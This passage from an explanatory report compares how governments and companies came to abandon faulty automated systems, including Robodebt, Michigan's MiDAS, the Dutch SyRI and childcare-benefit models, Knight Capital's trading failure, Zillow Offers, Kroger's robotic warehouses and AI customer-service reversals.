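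The misconduct findings also came late. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the 2015 proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission referred neither for prosecution, because criminal courts could not use key admissions made to its investigators. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as a minister and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission had earlier found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled.

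Adding the settlements, up to A$660.5 million, to the A$971 million that Money magazine lists as costs to government agencies gives an estimated loss of about A$1.6 billion, nearly as much as the government had hoped to save. SBS put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which is almost exactly the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements. If SBS reached its figure that way, it is a poor measure of the government's loss, because the government had never collected about A$1 billion of the debts, and the A$751 million it refunded already belonged to the people who received it.

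### MiDAS: fraud by default

Michigan used a similar shortcut for unemployment benefits. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system cost about $47 million, and the agency cut hundreds of jobs around the same time.

MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with what their employers had reported. In some cases it spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, so someone who had worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have been earning while on benefits. When the records disagreed, the software sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that people no longer on benefits had little reason to check. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud without any staff looking at the case.

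Michigan law defined fraud as intentional, but MiDAS treated a failure to respond as proof of intent. The penalty for fraud was four times the overpayment, so someone accused of taking $1,000 too much could owe $5,000 before interest, and the state could collect it from wages and tax refunds. The agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016.

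Lawyers for claimants, including those at a University of Michigan law clinic, noticed a surge in fraud cases in 2014. In April 2015 the United Auto Workers union and several claimants sued in federal court. The agency ended fully automated fraud findings that August, roughly a year after the lawyers' first warnings. In October the US Department of Labor, which oversees state unemployment programmes, told states they could not rely on a computer match alone. The withdrawal was partial, because the agency kept using MiDAS to process claims.

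The best-known error rate, 93%, comes from the agency's first review, which covered 22,427 automated findings. A 2017 review covered nearly three times as many cases.

| Findings between October 2013 and August 2015 | Cases | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Made with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, the two groups contained about 44,000 wrongful accusations. The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, although they may have handled different kinds of cases. Even with staff involved, accusations were wrong almost half the time, so adding a person to the process would not have been enough to fix it.

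The agency maintained that claimants had received notice and could have appealed. When some of them brought a class action for damages in state court, the state argued that they had sued too late and that it was immune from such claims. Michigan's Supreme Court rejected the timing argument in 2019 and the immunity argument in 2022, the latter by four votes to three. The state settled for $20 million that October, having already refunded about $21 million. The legislature had reduced the penalties in 2017, two years after the automated findings ended.

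### SyRI: a system without known victims

Two Dutch systems had different owners and ended for different reasons, though some papers treat them as one. The Ministry of Social Affairs was responsible for SyRI (System Risk Indication), which searched for several kinds of fraud. The tax authority used another model to select childcare benefit applications for checking.

A SyRI project began when local authorities and government agencies asked the ministry to examine an area, usually a poor neighbourhood. The law allowed them to combine 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, housing, debts and benefits. A separate organisation replaced names with codes, ran the data through a risk model, and decoded only the records the model marked as suspicious. Government analysts then reviewed those records and could recommend an investigation. The ministry kept the model secret and did not notify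 people whose records were marked.

The Dutch data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, objected to the rules in 2014, before they came into force, but the government went ahead. In 2018 a group of civil rights organisations and two well-known writers sued, and the country's largest trade union joined them. The UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, Philip Alston, wrote to the court in support. The newspaper de Volkskrant reported in 2019 that SyRI's projects had uncovered no new fraud, and Rotterdam's mayor stopped the project there.

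The Dutch government argued that SyRI was used only to suggest whom to investigate, that people made every decision, and that publishing the model would help fraudsters avoid detection. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but they could not check whether the intrusion was proportionate or whether the system discriminated against poor people or migrants, because the government would not reveal how the model worked.

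The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended about six years after the first objections. Dutch law lets organisations sue in the public interest, so the claimants did not have to find someone whom SyRI had wrongly accused. This mattered because people who never learned of their risk score could hardly have complained about it. Suing in the public interest also meant that the ruling led to no compensation scheme.

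### The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

The tax authority used its risk model from 2013 to 2019, according to Frimpong. Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the model scored their applications for the risk of error or fraud. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, without being told why they had scored high.

The data protection authority found in 2020 that the model used whether an applicant was Dutch, and that the tax authority separately kept records of dual nationality that it should have deleted. The regulator judged both practices unlawful. Frimpong's account differs slightly, describing dual nationality as one of the risk factors.

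The model selected people for checks, but the worst harm came from what officials did next. If parents could not document part of their own contribution to childcare costs, the tax authority often demanded the whole year's benefit back. A missing €100 could lead to a debt of €10,000. Officials also investigated childcare agencies without using the model, and stopped payments to all of an agency's clients at once. Switching the model off would therefore have spared some families a check without changing how officials treated the rest.

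In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them. Managers set the memo aside. That August the National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion about more than 200 families, but the tax authority delayed paying them. Journalists at RTL Nieuws and Trouw investigated, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept questioning ministers, using what parents and reporters had found.

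The tax authority's main defence was that the law required it to recover the full amount. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, had accepted that reading for years but reversed itself in October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal the following month. The tax authority had already stopped using the model by then.

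Frimpong cites the inquiry's figure of about 26,000 wrongly accused families and adds that child-protection services removed more than 1,600 children from affected homes. More parents came forward once the government offered each recognised victim at least €30,000. By 2025 nearly 70,000 had applied, and officials had recognised around 40,000 as victims. Many were still waiting for a decision on damages beyond the basic payment, and the scheme's expected cost had passed €7 billion. Palmen, whose memo had been ignored, became the minister responsible for compensation in December 2024.

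### Home-care hours in Arkansas and Idaho

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. The state's Department of Human Services then introduced an algorithm called RUGs. A nurse asked more than 280 questions, and the software used some of the answers to place the person in one of 23 groups, each with its own allowance of hours. The nurse could not change the result. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

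The department said that the algorithm was more objective, because nurses had given different numbers of hours to people with similar needs. That is a reasonable argument for consistent rules, but Johnson and colleagues report that nobody in the state could explain one recipient's cut. The litigation revealed that the software mishandled diabetes and, in some calculations, left out cerebral palsy. These errors had affected hundreds of people.

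Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, made two arguments. The first was that the state had violated due process, the constitutional rule that a state must give people fair notice and a chance to object before it takes away a benefit. A letter that did not explain the cut gave recipients no practical way to challenge it. A federal judge agreed in 2016 that the notices were inadequate, but the state could respond by writing better letters and keeping the algorithm.

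The second argument ended the algorithm's use. Arkansas law requires agencies to publish new rules and let the public comment on them. The department had announced changes to the programme without properly disclosing that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgement. A state judge temporarily blocked the system, then declared the rule invalid in May 2018. The department tried to bring the algorithm back through an emergency rule, which the judge also blocked. This argument was much easier to prove than inaccuracy because the lawyers only had to compare what the department had published with what it did.

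Plaintiffs in Idaho won because the algorithm itself was flawed. The state's Department of Health and Welfare used a formula to set care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities, and some of those budgets fell sharply in 2011. When families asked why, the department refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. It defended the formula as a fair way to divide limited funds according to need.

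The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued in 2012 and obtained the formula through the court. Experts found that its designers had thrown out about two-thirds of their original data because the records were incomplete or contained errors. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the tool was too unreliable to satisfy due process, since it produced arbitrary cuts that people had no effective way to contest. The state agreed in 2017 to develop a replacement and protect existing budgets in the meantime.

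The ACLU needed four years and help from outside statisticians to win a ruling against what was essentially a spreadsheet. Its clients could not have paid for that work. The Arkansas case needed less statistical expertise, but it still took a legal aid office more than two years and separate cases in federal and state courts.

### Who could force a stop

| System | Early warning | Stopped | Main pressure | Payments to those affected |
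|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | November 2014, government lawyers | November 2019 | Test case, Solicitor-General's advice | About A$751 million in refunds, up to A$587 million in compensation |
| MiDAS fraud findings | 2014, claimants' lawyers | August 2015 | Federal lawsuit | About $41 million, including the settlement's legal costs |
| SyRI | 2014, data protection authority | February 2020 | Human-rights ruling | No scheme |
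| Dutch childcare model | March 2017, tax authority lawyer | 2019 | Press and parliament | Expected cost above €7 billion |
| Arkansas | 2016, care recipients | 2018 | State court ruling | $460,000 to three people |
| Idaho | 2011, care recipients | 2016 | Federal court ruling | Budgets protected |

Government lawyers in both Australia and the Netherlands were among the first to identify the problem, but they could only advise. Their memos mattered years later, when inquiries published them, providing evidence of what officials had known. Australia's second Robodebt settlement was almost five times the size of the first, largely because of this evidence.

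Watchdogs had mixed results. The Dutch Ombudsman judged the first group of cases correctly but could not make the tax authority pay. The Australian Ombudsman probably prolonged Robodebt by appearing to clear it. The tribunal, the information commissioner and the office that coordinates government legal work also failed to hinder the scheme, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Michigan's auditor general reported in 2016, after the automated findings had ended.

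Journalists and legislators achieved most when they worked together, as they did in the Netherlands. In June 2017 an Australian Senate committee recommended suspending Robodebt, but the government ignored the recommendation. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) studied cancelled government systems in several countries and found that such pressures usually work in combination. In most of these six cases, though, officials gave way only when a court had ruled against them or seemed likely to.

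Courts were slow partly because an agency can avoid a ruling by giving in to each person who sues, as Australia's agency did with Masterton. The people suing also needed someone else to cover the legal costs, and each time a union, a law firm working without a fee, a legal aid office or a civil rights group did so.

The delays are striking for Robodebt and MiDAS because nobody depended on either system to receive a benefit. But both agencies, like the Post Office with Horizon, recorded their systems' errors as debts that other people owed, so the faults looked like savings or income. An Australian minister who stopped Robodebt would also have had to fill the resulting gap in the budget.

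Some governments turned to automation again after losing in court. Arkansas introduced a different assessment tool in 2019, this time after consulting the public. The Dutch government wrote a new law, which opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI", that allows agencies to combine personal data to look for fraud and other crimes. It took effect in March 2025.

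## When do companies switch off automation they have paid for?

Robodebt and MiDAS ran for years partly because their errors looked like savings or income to the agencies that ran them. A company that loses its own money through faulty automation has a stronger reason to stop, but it also has to know how. When the trading firm Knight Capital's software failed in 2012, the firm did not know how to stop it. Zillow, Kroger and Sainsbury's had more time, and each gave up automation that had cost it hundreds of millions or more.

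### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight was an American broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS system split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent those to the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated the system's failure. Its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers.

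Power Peg had relied on a counter that added up the shares already traded and stopped it once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on, so that an order carrying the marker would now switch on the new code. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

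At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, SMARS began processing orders for pre-market trading, and an internal system started sending staff emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. Anyone who had read the first one would have had almost an hour and a half to find the missed server before the market opened.

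At 9:30 the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the marker switched on Power Peg. It had no working counter, so it kept sending orders to the exchanges after the customer's request had been filled. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account collected trades from several sources. The limit was not connected to the flow of orders, so exceeding it did not stop SMARS.

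Technicians looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. At some point in the next 45 minutes (the SEC gives no exact time), they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Removing the latest change was a natural thing to try, but it made matters worse, because orders with the marker were still arriving and now activated Power Peg on all the servers.

Knight stopped the orders about 45 minutes after the market opened. By then, SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

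The rollback failed because Knight restored the old software while orders still carried the marker. The old software had run for years without trouble because no orders carried the marker until 1 August. Knight could have discovered the problem beforehand by running the old software on the new kind of order.

It would have been safer to disconnect SMARS first and look for the fault afterwards. If the losses built up evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million. But Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting it would also have delayed customers' legitimate orders, which technicians may have been reluctant to do on their own authority.

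Knight had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

The August losses brought Knight Capital close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). It merged with another trading company, GETCO, the following July. The SEC (2013) announced that the $12 million penalty was the first under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the market. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

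### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought and resold homes, using an algorithm to help price them. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021).

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) describes how quickly the business ended. On 17 October Bloomberg reported that Zillow had stopped making new offers for the rest of the year. Zillow blamed a shortage of labour, but it had also been paying more for homes than it could resell them for. On 1 November Bloomberg reported that Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to large investors for roughly $2.8 billion, and the next day Zillow announced that it was closing the business.

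Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the following quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. It had already signed contracts with some of the owners, so it had to keep buying homes at a loss after deciding to leave the business. It announced no payment to an outside partner. It planned to cut about a quarter of its workforce, or 1,600 to 2,000 jobs based on differing newspaper headcounts.

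Rich Barton, Zillow's co-founder and chief executive, said house prices had been far harder to forecast than the company expected. That may not be the only reason Zillow stopped buying homes, because the company also said it could not renovate and resell them fast enough. It was buying three homes for every one it sold, so even a small error in its forecasts would have been expensive. The published figures do not separate the cost of bad forecasts from the cost of buying too fast.

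The division that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax that quarter, while the division that ran Zillow's websites and sold advertising to estate agents made $130 million. Barton pointed out that Zillow Offers had served only a small portion of customers, so Zillow could close it without endangering its profitable business.

Zillow's shares fell 11.5% on the day of the announcement and another 17.6% in early trading the next morning, according to TipRanks. Investors were reacting to poor results as well as to the closure, so the fall does not show that they thought Zillow should have kept buying homes.

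### Kroger's robotic warehouses

In 2018 the American supermarket chain Kroger signed a contract with Ocado, a British company whose robots collect groceries for online orders in large warehouses. It was Ocado's biggest deal up to then (Fortune (2018)). The two companies planned to build 20 warehouses in three years, according to Sharecast News (2025), but seven years later there were eight.

In November 2025 Kroger (2025) announced that in January 2026 it would close three of its automated warehouses, in Wisconsin, Maryland and Florida. It took a charge of about $2.6 billion for the closures and for the whole network's failure to meet financial expectations, so part of the charge probably relates to warehouses that Kroger kept. Kroger expected the changes to its online business to increase operating profit by about $400 million in 2026.

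Kroger could close the warehouses because it could fill the orders from its shops instead. Delivery companies such as Instacart and DoorDash could take the groceries to customers, sometimes within 30 minutes. Ron Sargent, the interim chief executive, said on Kroger's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that DoorDash had fulfilled a million orders in its first month. He expected to keep most online customers, but this forecast applied only to areas where Kroger also had shops.

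Kroger had to compensate its supplier, Ocado, which at first expected more than $250 million for the three closures. Ocado's *Update on Kroger Partnership* (2025) put the final payment at $350 million, which also covered a planned warehouse in North Carolina that Kroger cancelled. Ocado expected to lose about $50 million in fees from the three sites in the first year, so even the original estimate equalled at least five years of those fees. The payment was still less than the gain Kroger itself forecast for 2026, though that forecast includes the benefits of using its shops more.

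Total Retail's *Kroger to Close 3 Automated Delivery Fulfillment Sites, Losing $2.6B*, citing USA Today, reports that more than 1,000 workers at the warehouses lost their jobs. The total may be higher, because layoff notices listed in an automated news summary, AllMind AI's *Kroger to close 3 automated fulfillment facilities across multiple US states*, add up to about 1,600 in Wisconsin and Florida alone.

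Kroger's shares rose by less than 1% on the morning of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Kroger to Close Delivery Centers, Take $2.6 Billion Hit* (2025). Ocado's shares fell 17% that day and recovered 6% when it announced the $350 million payment, according to *Ocado to Receive $350 Million Payout as Kroger Shuts Robotic Warehouses* (2025).

Kroger kept using automation. It retained five of Ocado's warehouses, ordered more capacity for the one in Detroit and still planned to open another in Phoenix. In October 2026 it announced that it would cut 3,000 corporate jobs over three years while using more AI (ABC News' *Kroger to lay off 3K corporate employees over 3 years* (2026)).

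### Sainsbury's automated depots

Kroger's shops were already filling online orders when it closed its warehouses. But the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's, which had automated the depots that supplied its shops, had to rebuild part of what it needed to operate without the automation.

According to The Grocer, Sainsbury's spent three years and about £3 billion under chief executive Sir Peter Davis on replacing its computer systems, reorganising its supply chain, refurbishing shops and adding non-food products. The Independent's *Sainsbury's unveils £2.5bn rescue plan* attributes the whole £3 billion to distribution and computer systems, which is probably too much if The Grocer's list is right. In May 2004, the company reported in Investegate's *Final Results* that it had closed 15 older depots, moved their work into seven new sites and opened four automated depots in 18 months.

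The new systems often failed to get goods onto the shelves. In March 2004 Sainsbury's reported falling sales and its shares dropped 7% (The Independent). Davis handed over to Justin King that month, as planned, and stayed on as chairman, but he left that summer after a dispute over a £2.4 million bonus (FoodNavigator, *Davis quits as Sainsbury warns on profits*, 2004).

In October, seven months after taking over, King published Sainsbury's *Business Review* (2004), which announced write-offs of £140 million for computer systems and £120 million for automated equipment in the new depots. These were mostly accounting losses on money the company had already spent. Of the review's total cost of £550 million, only about £100 million was cash. But Sainsbury's still expected to spend another £200 million over two years on repairing and completing its systems and supply chain.

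Sainsbury's kept open a depot it had planned to close, reopened another for Christmas and brought in staff to do by hand what the automated systems could not, all to keep the shops supplied. It could do this because some of the old buildings were still available.

It is unclear how much automation Sainsbury's abandoned. Progressive Grocer's *Sainsbury's Dumps Inefficient Systems* reported that the company would stop using its automated supply system, close some of the new depots and manage stock levels by hand. Sainsbury's itself described only manual support where systems were failing, some computer systems that could no longer be used and others that needed more work. On that account, it stopped using part of the automation and repaired the rest.

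Sainsbury's also renegotiated its contract with Accenture, the consulting firm that ran its computer systems, and began rebuilding its own technical staff. It announced no compensation payment. It planned to cut about 750 head-office jobs and hire 3,000 people for its shops.

Sainsbury's halved its dividend. It made an operating loss of £190 million that year, after a profit of £496 million the year before, according to its *Final Results*. But its share price was 288.5p in May 2005, according to the BBC, about 10% higher than after the fall in March 2004. The Independent reported that annual underlying profit had reached £543 million by 2009. King had also invested in lower prices, better products and refurbished shops, so the recovery is weak evidence that abandoning the systems was right.

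### Reversals of AI customer service

In recent cases, companies have reversed the job cuts that came with automation more often than the automation itself. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to sort incoming calls. The bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*.

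The Finance Sector Union, which represents bank workers, gave a different account in *WIN*. Its members said that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. Staff could stay, move to another job there or leave with a redundancy payment.

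Outsiders could confirm the reversal and the apology, but not the number of calls, which the union accused the bank of refusing to disclose. Both accounts could be true if the bot took 2,000 calls a week off staff while total calls grew by more than that. According to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), the bank conceded that workloads had increased, which supports the union's main point.

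The bank appears to have kept the bot. It has since planned to extend another AI agent, which directs customers to the right support, beyond its retail business (iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*). In November 2026 the heads of Australia's four largest banks were due to answer questions in parliament about AI and job cuts, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

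In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, according to *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026) by the Chinese business outlet 字母榜. Klarna said the assistant had done the work of 700 full-time staff and expected it to improve that year's profits by $40 million. But in 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had gone too far in using a chatbot to cut costs, and Klarna began recruiting human agents again, as Bussewitz describes in *What to consider if a company ... wants you back* (2026).

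All of Klarna's early figures came from the company, but simple arithmetic helps to interpret them. If 700 people handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, each would complete about 3,300, or one every three minutes of the working day. They could do that only if most questions were simple or if they handled several chats at once. The comparison with 700 staff is therefore poor evidence that the assistant could deal with difficult complaints.

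It is hard to know how common such reversals are. Careerminds, which provides career-transition services, surveyed 600 human-resources staff who had taken part in layoffs. Among those whose companies had cut jobs because of AI, 35.6% said the company had since refilled more than half of those jobs. In other studies, about a third of companies that had tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some or regretted the decision, according to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026). These figures measure different things, and Careerminds may benefit from attention to badly handled layoffs. Companies also don't always announce reversals, as Bussewitz points out.

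Rehiring can mean that a company has found a better division of work between people and software. In June 2026 Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 experienced engineers after its AI quality-control tools performed worse than expected. The company still credited AI with part of its improvement in quality.

### Do companies leave sooner than governments?

Companies do not always abandon automation faster than governments do. Zillow closed its home-buying business 16 days after the news that it had paused new offers, but United kept part of Denver's baggage system for ten years, and Kroger closed its first large robotic warehouses more than seven years after signing the contract. Among governments, Australia took five years to stop Robodebt after the first legal warning, Michigan ended its automated fraud findings about a year after lawyers noticed the problem, and the Swedish region of Västra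 Götaland halted its health-record system in three days.

The evidence is also skewed in companies' favour. Courts and public inquiries tend to document the government systems that did the most harm for the longest time. Companies usually disclose a failure when they write it off, after they have decided to abandon the project. A firm that is still running a disappointing automated warehouse has little reason to publish the details.

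The decision to switch off a system seems to depend less on whether its owner is public or private than on who is affected by its errors and whether the owner can manage without it.

| System | Who bore most of the losses | Could the owner stop without a replacement? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow Offers | Zillow | Yes | Closed 16 days after news of the pause |
| Sainsbury's depots and supply systems | Sainsbury's | No | Partly abandoned within about two years of the first automated depot opening |
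| Robodebt | Benefit recipients | Yes | Stopped five years after the first warning |
| Horizon | Sub-postmasters | No | Still in service after 26 years |

Zillow and Robodebt are the most useful comparison, because neither owner needed the system for its main work. Zillow had to report its losses to investors every quarter, while Robodebt's errors looked like savings. An owner that can drop a whole line of business can therefore exit quickly, but it still needs a reason to do so.

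Kroger shows that losses do not always lead to a quick exit either. A new warehouse may lose money because it does not work or because it has too few customers so far. If more orders might make it profitable, waiting can be reasonable, especially when the owner must compensate a supplier for closing early. Zillow's losses were easier to interpret because it could compare what it had paid for each home with what buyers were now likely to offer.

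New leaders can also speed up an exit. King had not chosen the systems that Sainsbury's wrote off, and could attribute the losses to Davis. Sargent was interim chief executive when Kroger closed its warehouses. But Barton was still in charge of Zillow when it abandoned its home-buying business, so a change of leader is not necessary if the losses are large enough. Canada's experience with Phoenix showed that a change of leader is not sufficient either.

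Competition probably matters mainly because it means the owner loses money when automation fails. A Sainsbury's customer who found empty shelves could go to Tesco, and Sainsbury's lost the sale, whereas someone with a false Robodebt demand could not choose another welfare agency. Companies can also avoid this pressure when their customers have no better option or when the harm falls on employees. Commonwealth Bank did not report losing customers over its 45 job cuts. It backed down after its staff's union took it to a tribunal, much as governments backed down when claimants took them to court.

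## What usually comes before a withdrawal?

Commonwealth Bank backed down under pressure from a union, and Australia's government backed down in response to a test case, but we can't tell from individual cases which pressures are common. Two research teams have assembled larger collections, one of cancelled government systems and one of algorithms that people had campaigned against. In both collections, public criticism preceded many of the withdrawals. However, both teams found many of their cases through published criticism, so the collections may overstate how often it comes before a withdrawal.

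### Sixty-one government systems

Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab looked for automated decision systems that governments had paused or cancelled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. During 2020 they asked experts in different countries for examples and searched news reports, government documents and websites. They then looked more closely at 12 cases in fraud detection, child welfare and policing, and interviewed 23 people.

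They found 61 systems, 33 of them in North America. Of the 61, 32 were in policing and law. Governments had stopped 31 after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. Authorities had blocked the other 18 in advance through bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition. The researchers warn that police in some of those places may already have tried the technology through outside suppliers.

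For each system, the team recorded every factor that had contributed to the decision.

| Factor | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
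| Government decision about procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company stopped offering the system | 3 |

The entries add up to 147, or about 2.4 factors per system, so the table can't show which factors would have been enough by themselves. Only ten of the 19 cases of "legal action" were lawsuits or formal complaints, and in the other nine a city council passed a ban.

The most common factor was doubt within government about whether a system did its job. The German state of Baden-Württemberg, for example, stopped using its predictive policing software, PRECOBS, after asking outside experts to review it. Such decisions resemble a company's decision to drop a disappointing product, and they attract less attention than a scandal.

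Of the 31 withdrawals of systems already in use, 17 involved critical media coverage and 18 followed a government review or legal challenge, so at least four involved both. Redden and colleagues conclude that governments usually withdraw a system in use after such pressure. "Often" would be more accurate than "usually", since 14 of the 31 had no critical coverage on record.

### Forty contested algorithms

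Johnson and colleagues reviewed three databases of AI incidents in the second half of 2023. They added cases from research articles, experts and web searches, including searches for campaigns outside Western countries. They chose 40 cases, 16 of them outside the United States, and stopped when new cases revealed no new themes. They built a timeline for each case and sorted the events into six phases.

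In the first phase, discovery, outsiders learn that an algorithm exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for more than a year before the public heard about it. In the next phase, diagnosis, critics collect evidence by testing the algorithm's outputs or investigating its design. Legal aid groups in Missouri worked with home-care nurses to fill out assessments for 1,200 patients and estimate the effects of a proposed algorithm.

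Critics then publicise their findings (dissemination), and the owner responds (dialogue), sometimes denying the problem at first and later retracting the denial. Next, the owner repairs the algorithm, abandons it or changes nothing (decision), unless a court or lawmaker decides instead. In the last phase, death, the owner stops using the algorithm and may or may not correct its past decisions.

Phases can repeat or be missing, and their speed varies greatly. The National Eating Disorders Association announced it was ending its chatbot two days after an activist posted the bot's harmful advice. In 2019, Jordan's government launched an algorithm for distributing cash aid. It changed the algorithm after complaints and was still using it when Johnson and colleagues wrote their paper.

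Montealegre and Keil's four phases describe how managers come to give up a project, while these six mostly describe pressure from outside. The six are just as loose, and Johnson and colleagues advise critics not to treat them as steps to follow.

Owners chose to stop using most of the 24 abandoned algorithms, though some of these choices were made under heavy pressure, as Oregon's may have been. Withdrawal took much longer, often several years, when a court or regulator forced it. The lawyers for Idaho's care recipients worked 2,000 hours on their case and spent more than $40,000 on experts. The courts may not have caused the delay, because owners who give in early never reach a judgment, and the cases that do reach one tend to involve the most stubborn owners.

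### Oregon's screening tool

When someone in Oregon reports suspected child abuse or neglect, a hotline screener decides whether social workers should investigate. In 2018 the state's Department of Human Services began giving screeners a risk score from an algorithm. The department developed the tool from 203,000 reports made between 2013 and 2016, according to a department presentation. The tool estimated how likely it was that, within two years, a child would be placed in care or named in another report that screeners sent for investigation.

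Screeners had closed 54% of the old reports without an investigation. About three in ten children appeared in a later report that led to one, and this share was similar whether or not screeners had sent the earlier report for investigation. This may be why the department wanted help. The designers also knew that past decisions could contain racial bias, and the Oregon Department of Human Services' *Safety at Screening Report* describes statistical procedures for correcting it.

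The criticism that preceded the withdrawal of Oregon's tool was about the algorithm that inspired it, used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Carnegie Mellon University researchers found that in its first years the Allegheny tool flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for "mandatory" neglect investigations, according to Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services Ends Its Use of Child Abuse Risk* (2022). After the Associated Press reported this in spring 2022, Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon, asked the state's Department of Human Services about racial bias in its own tool.

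In Johnson and colleagues' terms, discovery and diagnosis took place in Pennsylvania, the press did the dissemination, and the senator's questions began the dialogue. The decision came on 19 May, when the department told staff by email that they would stop using the tool at the end of June. PBS's *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (2022) reports that the department said it had done "extensive analysis" and wanted to reduce disparities in which families it investigated. As far as Johnson and colleagues know, the department did not reopen cases that screeners had closed while using the scores.

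Johnson and colleagues also identify seven factors that affected whether and how quickly owners gave up an algorithm. Oregon's tool had some, but not all, of the features that favour giving one up quickly.

| Factor | What favoured a quick exit | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Users or subjects | The people affected use the algorithm themselves | Screeners used it to make decisions about families |
| Value proposition | The owner states its aims, so critics can challenge them | The department said it would correct for racial bias |
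| Dependencies | Little else relies on the algorithm | Another screening method was available |
| Public notice | The owner announces its plans early | The department published reports on the tool |
| Access for auditors | Outsiders can test the algorithm | Only trained screeners could use it |
| Visibility of criticism | The press or social media spread the criticism | The Associated Press covered a similar tool |
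| Oversight | Lawmakers or regulators can step in | A senator asked questions |

The department gave up the tool within weeks of the press report, after about four years of use, but it was probably already preparing to switch to a replacement. The report may only have hastened the announcement. A spokesman said the algorithm would "no longer be necessary" because it did not fit the new screening process, called Structured Decision Making, according to Tech Newsday's *Oregon Scraps AI Tool Used In Child Welfare System* (2022). The manual for that process, Evident Change's *SDM Screening and Response Assessment* (2021), has a copyright date one year before the press report.

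Oregon's tool was a deployed system by July 2019, when about 90% of screeners had completed their training and were using it to make decisions, according to the Oregon Department of Human Services' *Safety at Screening Research Brief* (2019). Johnson and colleagues call it a pilot, which makes withdrawing it sound easier than it was.

### What the collections leave out

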